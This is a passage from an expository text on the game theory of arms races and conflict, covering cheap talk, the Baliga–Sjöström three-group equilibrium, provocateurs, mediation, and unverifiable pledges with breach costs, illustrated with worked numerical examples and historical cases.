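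To check a deviation by hand, take a member of the middle group with a cost of 0.18. It says Hawk and gets −0.95 × 0.18 = −0.171. If it said Dove and then pressed on, it would get 0.0075 − 0.18 = −0.1725. If it said Dove and held back against other Doves, it would get −0.009 − 0.18 = −0.189. Hawk is the best of the three, but it beats the trick by only 0.0015. The same calculation for one member of each group gives:

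| Cost | Hawk | Dove, then press on | Dove, then hold back against Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (very tough) | −0.095 | **−0.0925** | −0.185 |
| 0.18 (middle) | **−0.171** | −0.1725 | −0.189 |
| 0.50 (peaceful) | −0.475 | −0.4925 | **−0.205** |

Peaceful players have a strong reason to say Dove, but the other two groups are nearly indifferent between the two messages. A player in the middle group gains at most about 0.0024 by saying Hawk instead of Dove, while a player who holds back when the other side does not can lose 1.2.

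### What a listener learns from "Dove"

Before any talk, a player thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival is peaceful, a 15% chance that it is very tough, and a 5% chance that it belongs to the middle group. Hearing the reassuring message, Dove, rules out the middle group. The player then thinks the rival is more likely to be peaceful (84.2%), but also slightly more likely to be very tough (15/95, or 15.8%).

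Removing the middle group prevents the race. Suppose two players have said Dove to each other and start the same chain of reasoning. Committed aggressors still act aggressively, so players with costs just above theirs do too, and the cut-off climbs from 0.009 to 0.021, 0.036 and 0.054, a little faster than before. It reaches 0.197 at the ninth step and stops, because nobody who says Dove has a cost between 0.15 and 0.20. The next player up has a cost just above 0.20 and is willing to risk restraint. The multiplier condition in Theorem 1 holds for the whole population but fails for the players who say Dove.

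So a promise of restraint can work here without being evidence of good faith. Aumann objected that a player would make the promise whatever it planned to do, and that is true of the two outer groups. The peaceful and the very tough both make the promise, so a listener cannot tell them apart. The promise is still informative because the few players in between do not make it.

Most of the insincere Doves are not committed aggressors either. In the example, only one in sixteen of the very tough players has a cost below μ. The other fifteen would prefer that both sides hold back, but they do not hold back themselves because they might face another very tough player.

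All types do better than they would without talk. A player with a cost of 1 gets −0.23 on average instead of −1, and a player with a cost of 0.2 gets −0.19 instead of −0.2. Committed aggressors gain 0.0075 by exploiting peaceful players. But a peaceful player now has a 15% chance of holding back alone and losing 1.2, which never happened when everyone raced. Baliga and Sjöström show that any equilibrium with some restraint carries this risk. Aggressors would have to identify themselves to prevent it, and they have no reason to warn the players they exploit.

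### How rare aggressors have to be

Theorem 2 is the paper's main result. For any probability below 1, such as 99%, there is an equilibrium with talk in which each player holds back with at least that probability, provided the multiplier condition holds and μ is small enough. As μ shrinks, both dividing lines move towards zero and nearly everyone belongs to the peaceful group.

"Small enough" turns out to be demanding. If d stays at 1.2 and costs still range evenly from 0 to 1, the same equations give these results:

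| Committed aggressors | Dividing lines | Both hold back | One exploits the other | Both press on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94% | 0.15 and 0.20 | 64.25% | 24% | 11.75% |
| 0.18% | 0.08 and 0.10 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.04% | 0.041 and 0.05 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 0.021 and 0.025 | 95% | 4% | 1% |

For mutual restraint to occur in 90% of meetings, only about one player in 2,550 can be a committed aggressor. In this example, μ is both the temptation to press on alone and the share of players who always give in to it, so both have to be tiny. Baliga and Sjöström say that their result applies to rivals with a coordination problem and has no bearing on rivals who see a large advantage in striking first, because that situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

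At the other end, the arrangement fails altogether when μ is too high. Li and Wang (2013), in *Computing Equilibria of Semi-algebraic Economies Using Triangular Decomposition and Real Solution Classification*, used computer algebra to solve this game for costs spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their conditions imply that with d at 1.2, no three-group equilibrium exists once μ is above about 0.082. Just below that limit, both sides hold back in only about 39% of meetings. At this value of d, this kind of talk cannot help a player who thinks that one rival in ten is a committed aggressor.

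### Other ways to play the same game

Even when aggressors are rare enough, the rivals may not play this equilibrium. They can always ignore the messages, and under the multiplier condition they are then certain to race. They can also race after both send the message "Dove", because pressing on is still the best reply to a rival who presses on.

There is also a worse equilibrium in which messages carry information. Baliga and Sjöström found it as a second solution to the same two equations, and Li and Wang confirmed that their version of the game has exactly two such solutions when μ is small and d is above 1. In the example, the second solution puts the dividing lines at about 0.0096 and 0.498. The middle group is then nearly half the population, so about half of all pairs match a Hawk with a Dove, and those pairs always race. Both sides hold back in 49% of meetings, and exploitation falls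 to about 1%. The average payoff is −0.25, compared with −0.19 in the better equilibrium and −0.5 without talk. However, players with costs between about 0.015 and 0.39 do better in the second equilibrium than in the first.

The middle group's behavior is the hardest part of the theory to believe. Its members prefer compromise, yet they announce that they are hawks, and this announcement leads to a race 95% of the time. Farrell and Rabin expect listeners to start from the ordinary meaning of words, and such a listener would be unlikely to take two threats as an agreement to disarm. The mathematics would work just as well if the messages were "red" and "blue", but then the rivals would need some other way to learn what the words meant.

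The equilibrium also tolerates few mistakes by this group. Suppose the dividing lines stay at 0.15 and 0.20, and everyone knows that some of the middle group say Dove by mistake. If more than one in twenty of them do, or one in 400 of all players, the gap no longer stops the chain, and everyone who has exchanged Doves presses on. Each mistaken player would have gained at most 0.0024 by saying the right word. Different dividing lines might restore some restraint, but the players would have to find them.

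The race that talk is supposed to prevent may not happen in practice, because it requires players to go through eighteen steps of reasoning about what a rival thinks, which is a lot. A player who stopped after four steps would expect 5% of rivals to press on, and would hold back unless its own cost was below about 0.07. If real players reason like this, most would show restraint without any messages, and a pledge would get credit for restraint it did not cause. Experimenters have since tested the model in the laboratory, which is a better way to find out than more theory.

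### Two naval negotiations

Baliga and Sjöström use the British and German naval talks to illustrate their groups. They call British policy in 1912 a *sincere dovish strategy*, in which the peaceful group talks peace and arms only if the other side does not sound peaceful. Churchill wrote of the hope that something could "break the chain of blind causation". Germany's hard line counts as a Hawk, and a Dove and a Hawk lead to a race.

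In 1935 the British did much the same thing and got a more conciliatory reply. They worried that Hitler's real strength was hard to assess, but decided the risk of trusting him was worth taking. Hitler was following the *insincere dovish strategy* of a very tough player. Goebbels boasted in 1940 that Germany had hidden its real goals from its enemies until it was well armed. In the model, a peaceful player mistakenly trusts a very tough rival in 15% of its meetings, but it is still right to take the chance if such rivals are as rare as it believes.

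The cases illustrate the strategies but are weak evidence for the equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström assign each government to one of three groups after the event, so many histories would fit. The hawkish side in 1912 also fits the model badly when taken literally. If Germany belonged to the middle group, a hawkish message from Britain would have led both countries to stop building, and it is hard to find support for this in the record of that race.

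### Both sides must talk, and the doubt must be about each other

The three-group equilibrium needs messages in both directions. If only one side could speak, it would learn nothing about its rival from its choice of message. It would simply choose the message most likely to make the rival hold back, whatever its own cost, so all types would say the same thing. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, find the same in a model of two groups whose members meet generation after generation. Only the older player in each meeting can speak, and under standard assumptions free messages convey nothing. Messages convey some information once they have even a very small cost that differs across types of speaker.

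Gyarmathy and Lukyanov find that players send reassurance selectively when sending it substantially lowers their payoff. A well-meaning older player sends it only if it believes it saw aggression from the other side when it was young. Some hostile players send the same message, so the listener is only just willing to trust it. Even so, fewer conflicts start. Private reassurance does not shorten conflicts already under way, and if a failed attempt becomes public, later players are more suspicious and conflicts can last longer.

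Whether talk can help also depends on what the players are unsure about. In Schelling's formal model of surprise attack, each side may attack by accident because its warning system is unreliable, and each is quicker to attack because it knows this about the other. The result is a similar chain, but Baliga and Sjöström point out that talk cannot stop it. A government can describe its intentions, but this does not make its warning system more reliable.

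Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, raise a more serious problem. In their model, two countries are unsure whether military technology favours attack or defence. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if it favours attack and a stag hunt if it favours defence. Each country gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of which it favours.

A country with a high enough reading can be certain that the game is a stag hunt, and with a higher one it can be certain that its rival is certain too. But however high the reading, the countries' certainty about each other's certainty extends only through a limited number of levels. This allows a chain of reasoning like Baliga and Sjöström's, which starts from the lowest readings, where a country must refuse to cooperate. A country with a slightly higher reading thinks its rival's may well be lower than its own, so it refuses too,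 and so on through all the readings. Under Acharya and Ramsay's assumptions, neither country ever cooperates in the only equilibrium.

They then let the countries talk. They assume that each country wants the other to cooperate whatever it does itself, as in every conflict game, and on that assumption they find that talk fails in three cases:

- In a version where the readings are whole numbers, no exchange of messages produces any cooperation, however rich the vocabulary.
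- In two versions with continuous readings, talk fails if only one country can speak, for any finite number of messages.
- In those same two versions, talk also fails if both countries speak and each has two messages to choose from, as in Baliga and Sjöström's scheme. The proof assumes that the gain from returning a rival's restraint, rather than exploiting it, is less than a seventh of the loss from holding back against a rival who presses on.

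Acharya and Ramsay attribute the contrast to how players differ from one another. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, a player's own cost determines how it weighs a rival's restraint against knowing what the rival will do, so players with different costs can have reasons to send different messages. When the doubt is about a shared fact, a country learns from its reading about the situation and about its rival's reading, but different readings do not create the same differences in what countries want from talking. Acharya and Ramsay do not show that talk always fails in this case. In one of their examples, one country's messages make cooperation possible, but a country that presses on in that example would rather its rival pressed on too, which cannot happen in a conflict game. They leave open whether talk could succeed if both sides had more messages to choose from, and they say they are not sure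 how far their last result generalises.

The two theories also apply to history differently. Baliga and Sjöström cite the arms race before 1914 as a likely product of mutual distrust about motives. Acharya and Ramsay think the First World War fits their model better, because the powers were unsure how much advantage the technology of the time gave to attacking first. They leave the Second World War, which involved a dissatisfied Germany, to theories about private aims. If Acharya and Ramsay are right, talk was in principle more promising in the 1930s than before 1914, even though the agreement it produced in 1935 was with a committed aggressor.

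## When only one side wants compromise

In the games where talk helped most, nearly every player on both sides preferred compromise. In many rivalries, though, one side would rather settle than win, while the other wants to win. The stag hunt player, with d = 4, μ = 1 and c = 2, can represent the first side, the *compromiser*. It holds back if it thinks the chance that its rival will press on is below one third. Above that, it presses on to protect itself.

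When the compromiser knows it faces a committed aggressor (d = 4, μ = 1, c = 0.5), the only equilibrium is for both sides to press on. The aggressor presses on whatever the compromiser does, so the compromiser presses on too and gets −2 instead of −4. Talk doesn't change this outcome, because the compromiser knows that the aggressor would gain by breaking any promise, and the aggressor would press on whether or not it believed the compromiser's promise.

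### A compromiser against an opportunist

An opportunist is harder to predict, because it backs down from a rival who presses on. Give it the payoffs from the chicken game (d = 1, μ = 4, c = 2), and suppose each side knows the other's numbers. The compromiser's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Opportunist presses on | Opportunist holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Compromiser presses on** | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |
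| **Compromiser holds back** | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

No pair of moves is stable, because the compromiser always wants to match its rival's move and the opportunist always wants to do the opposite. If both hold back, the opportunist does better by pressing on. The compromiser then presses on in self-defence, the opportunist backs down, and the compromiser relaxes, so both are holding back again.

The only equilibrium is therefore one in which both choose at random, and a player will randomise only if its two actions are equally good. The compromiser's net gain from pressing on is −1 + 3p, which is zero if the opportunist presses on one third of the time. The opportunist's net gain is 2 − 3p, which is zero if the compromiser presses on two thirds of the time. Multiplying these chances gives the outcomes:

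- Both hold back in 2/9 of cases (1/3 × 2/3).
- Both press on in 2/9.
- The compromiser presses on alone in 4/9.
- The opportunist presses on alone in 1/9.

The compromiser gets −4/3 on average and the opportunist gets −2/3. The compromiser presses on twice as often as the opportunist, so an observer who counted aggressive acts would wrongly blame it. The compromiser has to press on this often because only a high risk of a fight offsets the opportunist's large temptation.

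Real governments don't decide on weapons programmes at random, and the equilibrium doesn't require them to. Baliga and Sjöström cite a 1973 result by Harsanyi, which shows that small private differences in each side's costs can produce the same pattern. Each side then has a definite reason for its choice, which looks random only to its rival.

Talk cannot improve on these odds, because public talk can only select among a game's equilibria or mix them, and this game has just one. None of the individual statements is self-committing either. If the opportunist believed the compromiser's promise of restraint, it would press on, and the compromiser would no longer want to keep the promise. If the opportunist believed a threat, it would hold back, and the compromiser would no longer want to carry out the threat. The opportunist's promises and threats fail in the same way.

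### Seeing the rival's move

Now suppose the compromiser can see the opportunist's move before choosing its own, and the opportunist knows this. The compromiser will match that move, because matching gives it 0 rather than −1 if the opportunist has held back, and −2 rather than −4 if the opportunist has pressed on. The opportunist therefore gets 0 if it holds back and −2 if it presses on and starts a race, so it holds back. Both sides get 0, which is better for each of them than random play.

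The compromiser has the same preferences as before and, if it says anything, says the same thing. Promising to hold back if the opportunist does would add nothing, since the opportunist can already work out what the compromiser will do. If the compromiser couldn't see the opportunist's move, it could make the same promise but would have no way to carry it out.

The order of moves also matters. If the compromiser had to move first and the opportunist could see its move, the compromiser would press on, the opportunist would back down, and each would get a payoff of −1.

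Observation can produce restraint even when it is imperfect. Suppose the compromiser notices aggression with probability q, never raises a false alarm, and holds back if it notices nothing. An opportunist that presses on gets −2 if caught and 2 if not, or 2 − 4q on average, so it holds back if q is above one half. The committed aggressor from the start of the section has the same threshold. It prefers pressing on against any fixed choice by its rival, but against a rival that reliably matches it, it gets 0 for holding back and −0.5 for pressing on.

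### Why a lone speaker conveys nothing

A compromiser often doesn't know which kind of rival it faces. Suppose the first side's preferences are public, and its rival has a 40% chance of being a committed aggressor and a 60% chance of being another compromiser. Since 40% is above one third, the first side presses on, and so does the rival, whichever kind it is. Two compromisers can therefore end up with −2 each because one of them could not prove that it was a compromiser.

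The rival would gain by saying "I am not an aggressor" if the other side believed it. An aggressor would also gain by saying this, since it gets 0.5 against a side that trusts it and −0.5 against one that doesn't.

Baliga and Morris prove a general version of this. Suppose only the speaker has private information, the listener has just two actions, and every type of speaker wants the listener to choose the same one, whatever the speaker does. Then in every equilibrium the listener acts the same way after every message that speakers actually send. If one message made the preferred action more likely than another did, a speaker sending the less effective message could switch, keep its own action the same, and do better. Every conflict game satisfies the condition on preferences.

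A very small conflict of interest can block communication. In the earlier example, two firms can each invest, and each earns a return of 100 if both do. One firm is known to have a cost of 90, while the other has a cost of 90 with probability 80% and 110 otherwise. At 110 it will never invest, and that risk is enough to deter the first firm. If each firm loses 1 whenever the other invests, the high-cost firm has no reason to mislead its partner, so it admits its cost, and two low-cost firms can both invest. If each firm instead gains 1 when the other invests, the high-cost firm wants its partner to invest and would also claim a low cost. No investment then takes place in any equilibrium, even though joint investment would be worth more to both firms.

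The theorem can easily fail when its assumptions change. Baliga and Morris give an example where the listener has three actions and every type of speaker ranks them in the same order. One message leads to a gamble between the best and the worst, and another leads to the middle one. One type of speaker always sends the first message, while the other is indifferent and picks between the two at random. They call such communication very fragile. Messages can also convey information if the two sides' private information is correlated, because different listeners then interpret the same message differently. In an earlier version of their paper, they claimed that two-way talk could not help either, but they withdrew the claim after finding a counterexample. The counterexample has the same structure as the three-group equilibrium, with a middle group that sends its own message.

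### When one side's preferences are public

A compromiser facing a 40% chance of an aggressor is in trouble, but rare aggressors do much less damage if only one side has private information. In a footnote to *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström work out what happens in their arms race if one player's cost becomes public. The example here keeps the earlier numbers, with costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, d at 1.2 and μ at 3/320, so just under 1% of players are committed aggressors.

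Suppose everyone knows that player 2 has a cost of 0.5. Player 2 has to worry only about the 1% chance that player 1 is an aggressor, and at those odds it prefers to hold back. Player 1 can work this out, so it holds back too unless it is an aggressor. Fear doesn't escalate from there, because that would require each side to wonder whether the other was nervous.

Player 2 is willing to hold back if its cost is at least

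[1 − F(μ)]μ + F(μ)d,

which is about 0.0205 here. Its cost is that high 97.9% of the time, and player 1 is not an aggressor 99.1% of the time, so both hold back in about 97% of cases. The same numbers give very different results under other conditions:

| What the players know | Talk | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own costs | None | 0% |
| Only their own costs | Both sides, three-group equilibrium | 64% |
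| One side's cost is public | None | 97% |
| Both costs are public | None | 98% |

The last two rows describe the best equilibrium available, and a race remains possible in both. Accurate knowledge of one side's cost produces more restraint than an exchange of messages when both costs stay private. It also allows restraint when committed aggressors are more common. If one player in ten were a committed aggressor, the three-group equilibrium would not exist, but with one cost public both sides could still hold back 71% of the time.

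A government cannot talk its way into this position, because an aggressor would describe its preferences in the same words.

### Demands that show how much a side wants

A speaker with more than two possible requests has more to work with. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, studies states that make costless demands on each other. The political scientist James Fearon had concluded in 1995, from a similar model, that the size of such a demand conveys nothing, because a state that would settle for little may as well ask for a lot. Trager finds that it can convey resolve, meaning a willingness to fight for a better outcome, under two conditions:

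1. Both sides share the benefit of avoiding war, so a compromise is worth something to a state that would accept one.
2. A larger demand is less likely to succeed, even if the rival believes the threat behind it.

In an invented example, a state gets 1 if its rival grants everything it wants, 0 if the rival grants nothing, and 0.2 from a war. Of its possible rivals, 30% would grant everything rather than fight, and 80% would grant half. A moderate state values half at 0.6. It gets 0.52 on average by asking for half and 0.44 by asking for everything, so it asks for half. A hardline state values half at only 0.1, so it would rather fight than accept it. It gets 0.2 on average by asking for half and 0.44 by asking for everything, so it asks for everything. Neither state gains by making the other's demand, so a rival that hears the larger demand learns that half will not be enough.

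Moderates ask honestly for a compromise because demanding everything could lose them a deal they like. Without the first condition, they would have no compromise worth protecting. If the second condition failed and every credible demand succeeded, they would demand everything too. In most other theories of signalling, a state shows resolve by running a greater risk of war. Here, even a state that would never fight may prefer to ask for half, although the request makes it look weak, because asking for everything would probably get it nothing.

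Trager gives the example of Austria, which in 1859 insisted that Piedmont disarm and rejected a compromise that required Austria to pull its own troops back from the border. The British ambassador concluded that Austria would not accept any such arrangement. In February 1991, after Iraq had offered to leave Kuwait in 21 days, the United States demanded that it leave within seven. Iraq was unlikely to accept the shorter deadline because its army would have had to abandon its equipment. By insisting on that deadline, the United States showed that it cared about more than Kuwait's independence.

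These readings are plausible, though Trager acknowledges that both governments were sending many other signals at the time. On these readings, talk informed a rival but restrained nobody. Iraq did not accept the deadline, and the ground war went ahead. This mechanism cannot operate in a basic conflict game, because the only thing a player can ask of its rival is to hold back, and every type of player wants that.

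### Outsiders who provoke

In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add a third player to the two rivals, an extremist in country A who knows how costly aggression is to A's leader but not to B's. The extremist's only action is to make one public statement. The extremist is either a *provocateur*, who wants A to be aggressive, or a *pacifist*, who wants A to hold back. Both types want B to hold back, and everyone knows which type the extremist is.

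B can learn something true about A from a provocation, even though the provocateur's motives are obvious. Provoking B is a drawback in itself, so the provocateur has reason to do it only if A's leader will respond by switching from restraint to aggression.

The arms race example shows how much damage this can do if costs run from 0 to 1.5, so that a fifth of players always hold back. Without an outsider, only 3% of players press on. Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for these numbers gives an equilibrium in which the provocateur's behaviour depends on the cost to A's leader:

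- **Below 0.44**, the leader will press on anyway, so the provocateur stays quiet.
- **From 0.44 to 0.96**, the leader would hold back if all stayed calm but will press on out of fear after a provocation, so the provocateur acts.
- **Above 0.96**, the leader will hold back regardless, and the provocateur again stays quiet.

After a provocation, B knows that A will press on, so the 80% of those in B's position who don't always hold back press on too. A's leader expects this reaction, which justifies the leader's own fear.

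Silence is bad news as well. It tells B that A's leader is not in the middle range, which contains about a third of all leaders, all of whom would have held back if there were no provocateur. With those leaders ruled out, the chain of fear climbs much further than before, and B puts the chance that A will press on at 45% instead of 3%. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is the clue. The overall effect is severe:

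| Outcome | No outsider | One provocateur |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 94% | 23% |
| One presses on alone | 6% | 39% |
| Both press on | 0.1% | 38% |

All types of both players are worse off, including the most hawkish leaders of A, because each wants its rival to hold back and the rival is now more aggressive. Adding a second provocateur, in country B, can help or hurt in general, but in this example it reduces mutual restraint further, to about 16%.

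Baliga and Sjöström's examples of such provocation include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000 and attacks on India by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. In their theory, the attacks were moderately good news about Pakistan's leaders, because nobody needs to provoke a conflict for a leader who already wants one. The argument is ingenious, but an Indian government would need a lot of confidence in the model to be reassured by it.

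The two sides could ignore the provocateur and go back to 94%, because the uninformative equilibrium still exists. But neither side gains by being the only one to ignore the message. An appeal for both to stay calm is open to Aumann's objection that a leader who meant to press on would make the same appeal. Domestic politics can also remove the peaceful option. If B's leader gains more than d − μ in popularity by reacting aggressively, and some further conditions hold, only the equilibrium with provocations is left. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he dealt ineffectively with the Iranian hostage crisis.

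### Outsiders who pacify

A pacifist cannot influence the game when aggression by one side provokes the other. The statement that calms B also calms A, so the pacifist always sends it and nobody learns anything from it. Under strategic substitutes, where aggression by one side makes the other back down, it is the provocateur who has no influence. Any message that made A more aggressive would do so by making B more cautious, so the provocateur would always send it. The pacifist now faces a trade-off, because a message that gets A to back down also makes B more aggressive.

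Baliga and Sjöström interpret the pacifist's message as a peace rally, citing the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which proposed that Britain disarm unilaterally. The rally takes place only when A's leader is tough enough to press on in normal times but would back down from an emboldened rival.

With the payoffs from chicken, d = 1, μ = 4, and costs uniformly distributed from 0 to 5, each side holds back half of the time when there is no outsider, and both do so 25% of the time. Adding a pacifist in country A raises A's rate of holding back to 68%, lowers B's to 39%, and raises the chance that both hold back only slightly, to 25.7%. The chance that both press on falls from 25% to about 19%.

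So the pacifist's words produce restraint that would not have happened otherwise, but nearly all of it is on one side. The pacifist leaves every type of leader in A worse off and every type in B better off. Baliga and Sjöström find that, in general, mutual restraint can become more or less likely.

### What a mediator can add

A mediator also has only words to offer, but can choose what each side hears. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares mediators with direct talks and with arbitrators, who can enforce their decisions. In its model, two sides dispute a prize, and a war destroys part of it. Each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength.

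Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize, a strong side expects to win 80% of the rest from a weak one, and each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side then expects 0.64 of the prize from fighting a weak rival and 0.4 from fighting a strong one, an average of 0.52. If the only offer were an equal split, strong sides would refuse it, and war would follow in 75% of cases.

In direct talks, both sides declare their strength at the same time. A strong side that learns its rival is weak will accept nothing less than 0.64. This gives weak sides a good reason to bluff, and they will do so unless talks between two self-declared strong sides often fail. In the best honest equilibrium, those talks fail 82% of the time, and the overall chance of war is about 21%.

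A mediator hears each side in private. If one is strong and the other weak, the mediator proposes a 64–36 split 69% of the time and an equal split otherwise. If both are strong, the mediator proposes an equal split 43% of the time and walks out 57% of the time. A strong side that receives an equal offer cannot tell whether its rival is weak or strong, and is only just willing to accept. A side that claims to be strong therefore gains less against a weak rival than it would in direct talks, so bluffing is less attractive and the mediator can walk out less often. War follows in about 14% of cases, the lowest rate that even an arbitrator with full powers could achieve.

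The result depends on the mediator sometimes walking out when two strong sides have both told the truth, even though an equal split would prevent a war. Hörner and colleagues say that mediation may have no advantage over direct talks if the mediator cannot commit to this. Their comparison also covers only direct talks with one or two rounds of messages.

A more serious limit for conflict games is what each side keeps secret. In this model, each side's private strength affects what its rival would get from a war. Fey and Ramsay instead assumed that each side's secret was its own cost of fighting, and they found no advantage for private shuttle diplomacy over direct talks. Hörner and colleagues attribute the difference to that assumption. In the conflict game, too, a player's secret is its own cost. Baliga and Sjöström suggest in *The Hobbesian Trap* that a mediator might bring peace in some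 cases where direct talk fails, but they leave this for future research.

For the compromiser and the known opportunist, the answer is definite. Let a mediator advise each side privately, and write a for how often the advice is that both press on, b that only the compromiser does, k that only the opportunist does, and h that both hold back. Each side will follow its advice only if it cannot gain by doing the opposite:

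- The compromiser, advised to press on, obeys if 2a ≥ b.
- The opportunist, advised to hold back, obeys if b ≥ 2h.
- The compromiser, advised to hold back, obeys if h ≥ 2k.
- The opportunist, advised to press on, obeys if 2k ≥ a.

Together these give 2a ≥ b ≥ 2h ≥ 4k ≥ 2a, so all the terms must be equal. Both sides then hold back in 2/9 of cases, the same as without a mediator. To do better, the mediator would have to let the compromiser see what the opportunist had done.

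## Pledges that nobody can check

Rivals often cannot see each other's actions. A government can promise not to develop a weapon in secret, and a company can promise to finish its safety tests before a launch, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether either kept its word. Such *unverifiable pledges* are cheap talk unless breaking them hurts whoever made them.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account of how words can bind a speaker. A buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to get it for $16,000. Telling the seller that he won't pay more is useless if the seller knows that he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price he would now gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he won't pay more, and the seller can only take the offer or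 lose the sale.

The bet works only if the seller can see it and the buyer can't get out of it. If the seller can find the third party, he can offer them a modest sum to release the buyer.

People and governments stake their reputations more often than their money. Schelling points out that this requires the audience to know both what the speaker promised and what the speaker then did. When a pledge is unverifiable, the audience can't see whether the speaker kept it, even if everyone heard it.

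### How well the other side has to see

Between perfect sight and none there is a lot of room, and a little blurring might seem harmless. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that it isn't, and that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice removes the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out the payoffs of Bagwell's example. The original labels the actions with letters, but the game fits the definition of a conflict game, so the table can use the familiar terms, with the leader's payoff first:

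| | Follower holds back | Follower presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader presses on** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader does better by holding back. The follower takes advantage if the leader holds back, but backs down if the leader presses on. If they choose at the same time, the leader holds back, the follower takes advantage, and the leader gets a payoff of 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader presses on because the follower will then back down, and the leader gets a payoff of 5.

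Suppose the follower misreads the leader's move one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader will press on, it will treat any sign of restraint as a misreading and back down anyway. But then the leader can hold back and get 6, so the follower was wrong to be certain. If neither player randomises, the leader gets 4 in the only remaining equilibrium.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's claim depends on ruling out random choices. Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium that is close to the original outcome when the noise is small. With 1% noise, the leader presses on 99% of the time, and a follower that sees restraint still backs down about 49% of the time. The leader gets about 4.99 on average. Turocy's calculations show that this equilibrium exists as long as the follower reads the move correctly at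 least three quarters of the time.

Theory does not settle which equilibrium players will reach. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, Schlag and Oechssler (2001) studied many ways players might learn or evolve and found that almost all allow the outcome in which the first mover has no advantage. *The Fragility of Commitment* reaches a similarly gloomy result for a follower who can see the first move perfectly but whose payoff falls slightly if they look. In many standard games, the payoffs are the same as if the follower could not look, although the advantage returns if the players are less than fully rational.

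Laboratory results mostly supported van Damme and Hurkens. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a similar game for five rounds, with 20 leaders at each level of noise. With 1% noise, 13 leaders committed themselves in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. With no noise, it was 15 in the first round and 14 in the last, apparently because some players got bored and tried something different.

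Bagwell's leader commits to aggression, but the same reasoning applies to restraint. The compromiser (d = 4, μ = 1, c = 2) watched an opportunist (d = 1, μ = 4, c = 2) and matched its move. This worked even when the compromiser's observation was imperfect. It never raised a false alarm, so any alarm proved that the opportunist had been aggressive. If false alarms are possible and the compromiser is certain of the opportunist's restraint, it will dismiss every alarm, and the opportunist will exploit the compromiser.

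With a 1% chance of error in each direction, this game has a single equilibrium. The opportunist presses on about 0.5% of the time, the compromiser responds aggressively to about half of all alarms, and both hold back about 99% of the time. With a 10% chance of error, both still hold back about 89% of the time, compared with 22% when the compromiser sees nothing. So a rival needs some ability to observe the other side, though it can be imperfect.

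### What a breach cost does

Suppose a player that breaks a pledge of restraint loses k if others find out, which happens with probability r. The expected loss from breaking the pledge is then rk. The results that follow are derived from the payoff table, not taken from a published model, although economists do treat commitment in this way. For example, Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models the power to commit as a cost of making concessions.

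For a player that has pledged to hold back, the net gain from pressing on becomes

μ − c + (d − μ)p − rk.

This is the earlier expression with c + rk in place of c. A breach cost therefore has the same effect as a higher cost of pressing on, and a large enough breach cost changes a player's type.

Take the player from the prisoner's dilemma (d = 4, μ = 1, c = 0.5), whose gain from pressing on is 0.5 against a rival that holds back and 3.5 against one that presses on. If two such players exchange pledges, the result depends on rk:

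| Expected breach cost (rk) | Game between the two pledgers | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both press on |
| Between 0.5 and 3.5 | Stag hunt | Both hold back, or both press on |
| Above 3.5 | Restraint always best | Both hold back |

In the middle range, the pledges make restraint possible but don't guarantee it. If rk is 1, each player holds back only if it is at least five sixths sure that the other will. If neither is that sure, both press on and are penalized for it, so each gets −1.5 instead of the −0.5 it would have got without pledges. If rk is 3, each player needs to be only one sixth sure.

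A pledger whose rk is above 3.5 will hold back even if its rival presses on. If the rival has made no pledge, or one it can break without penalty, the rival gains 0.5 and the pledger loses 4.

Mistakes by the audience weaken the effect. If f is the probability that outsiders blame a player that has kept its pledge, the pledge's deterrent effect is only (r − f)k. An audience that is guessing blames players that keep their pledges as often as players that break them, so it provides no deterrence, however harsh it is.

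In chicken (d = 1, μ = 4, c = 2), by contrast, even a small breach cost has some effect. If both players pledge and rk is 1, each presses on one third of the time instead of two thirds, and the chance that both hold back rises from one ninth to four ninths. If rk is above 2, both always hold back.

When a compromiser faces a known opportunist, the effect of a pledge depends on who makes it. If the opportunist pledges and its rk is above 2, it holds back, so the compromiser does too. If only the compromiser pledges, it can make things worse, even though it is the side that most wants restraint. With an rk of 1, for example, its pledge leads the opportunist to press on two thirds of the time instead of one third. The compromiser still presses on two thirds of the time, because the opportunist's temptation hasn't changed. The chance that both hold back falls from 2/9 to 1/9, and the compromiser's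 average payoff falls from −4/3 to −8/3.

All of this assumes that the rival knows roughly how large rk is. A breach cost that only the pledger knows about may restrain the pledger, but it won't reassure anyone else. If nobody can ever detect a breach, r is zero, so rk is zero however large k is. Only an inner penalty, such as shame, can then restrain the pledger.

### Escape clauses and conditional pledges

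A binding pledge is dangerous when the rival might press on. The pledger either keeps the pledge and loses 4, or breaks it and suffers the breach penalty as well as the losses from the race. An escape clause removes that danger by releasing the pledger if the rival presses on. A player breaks this *conditional pledge* only if it presses on while the rival holds back.

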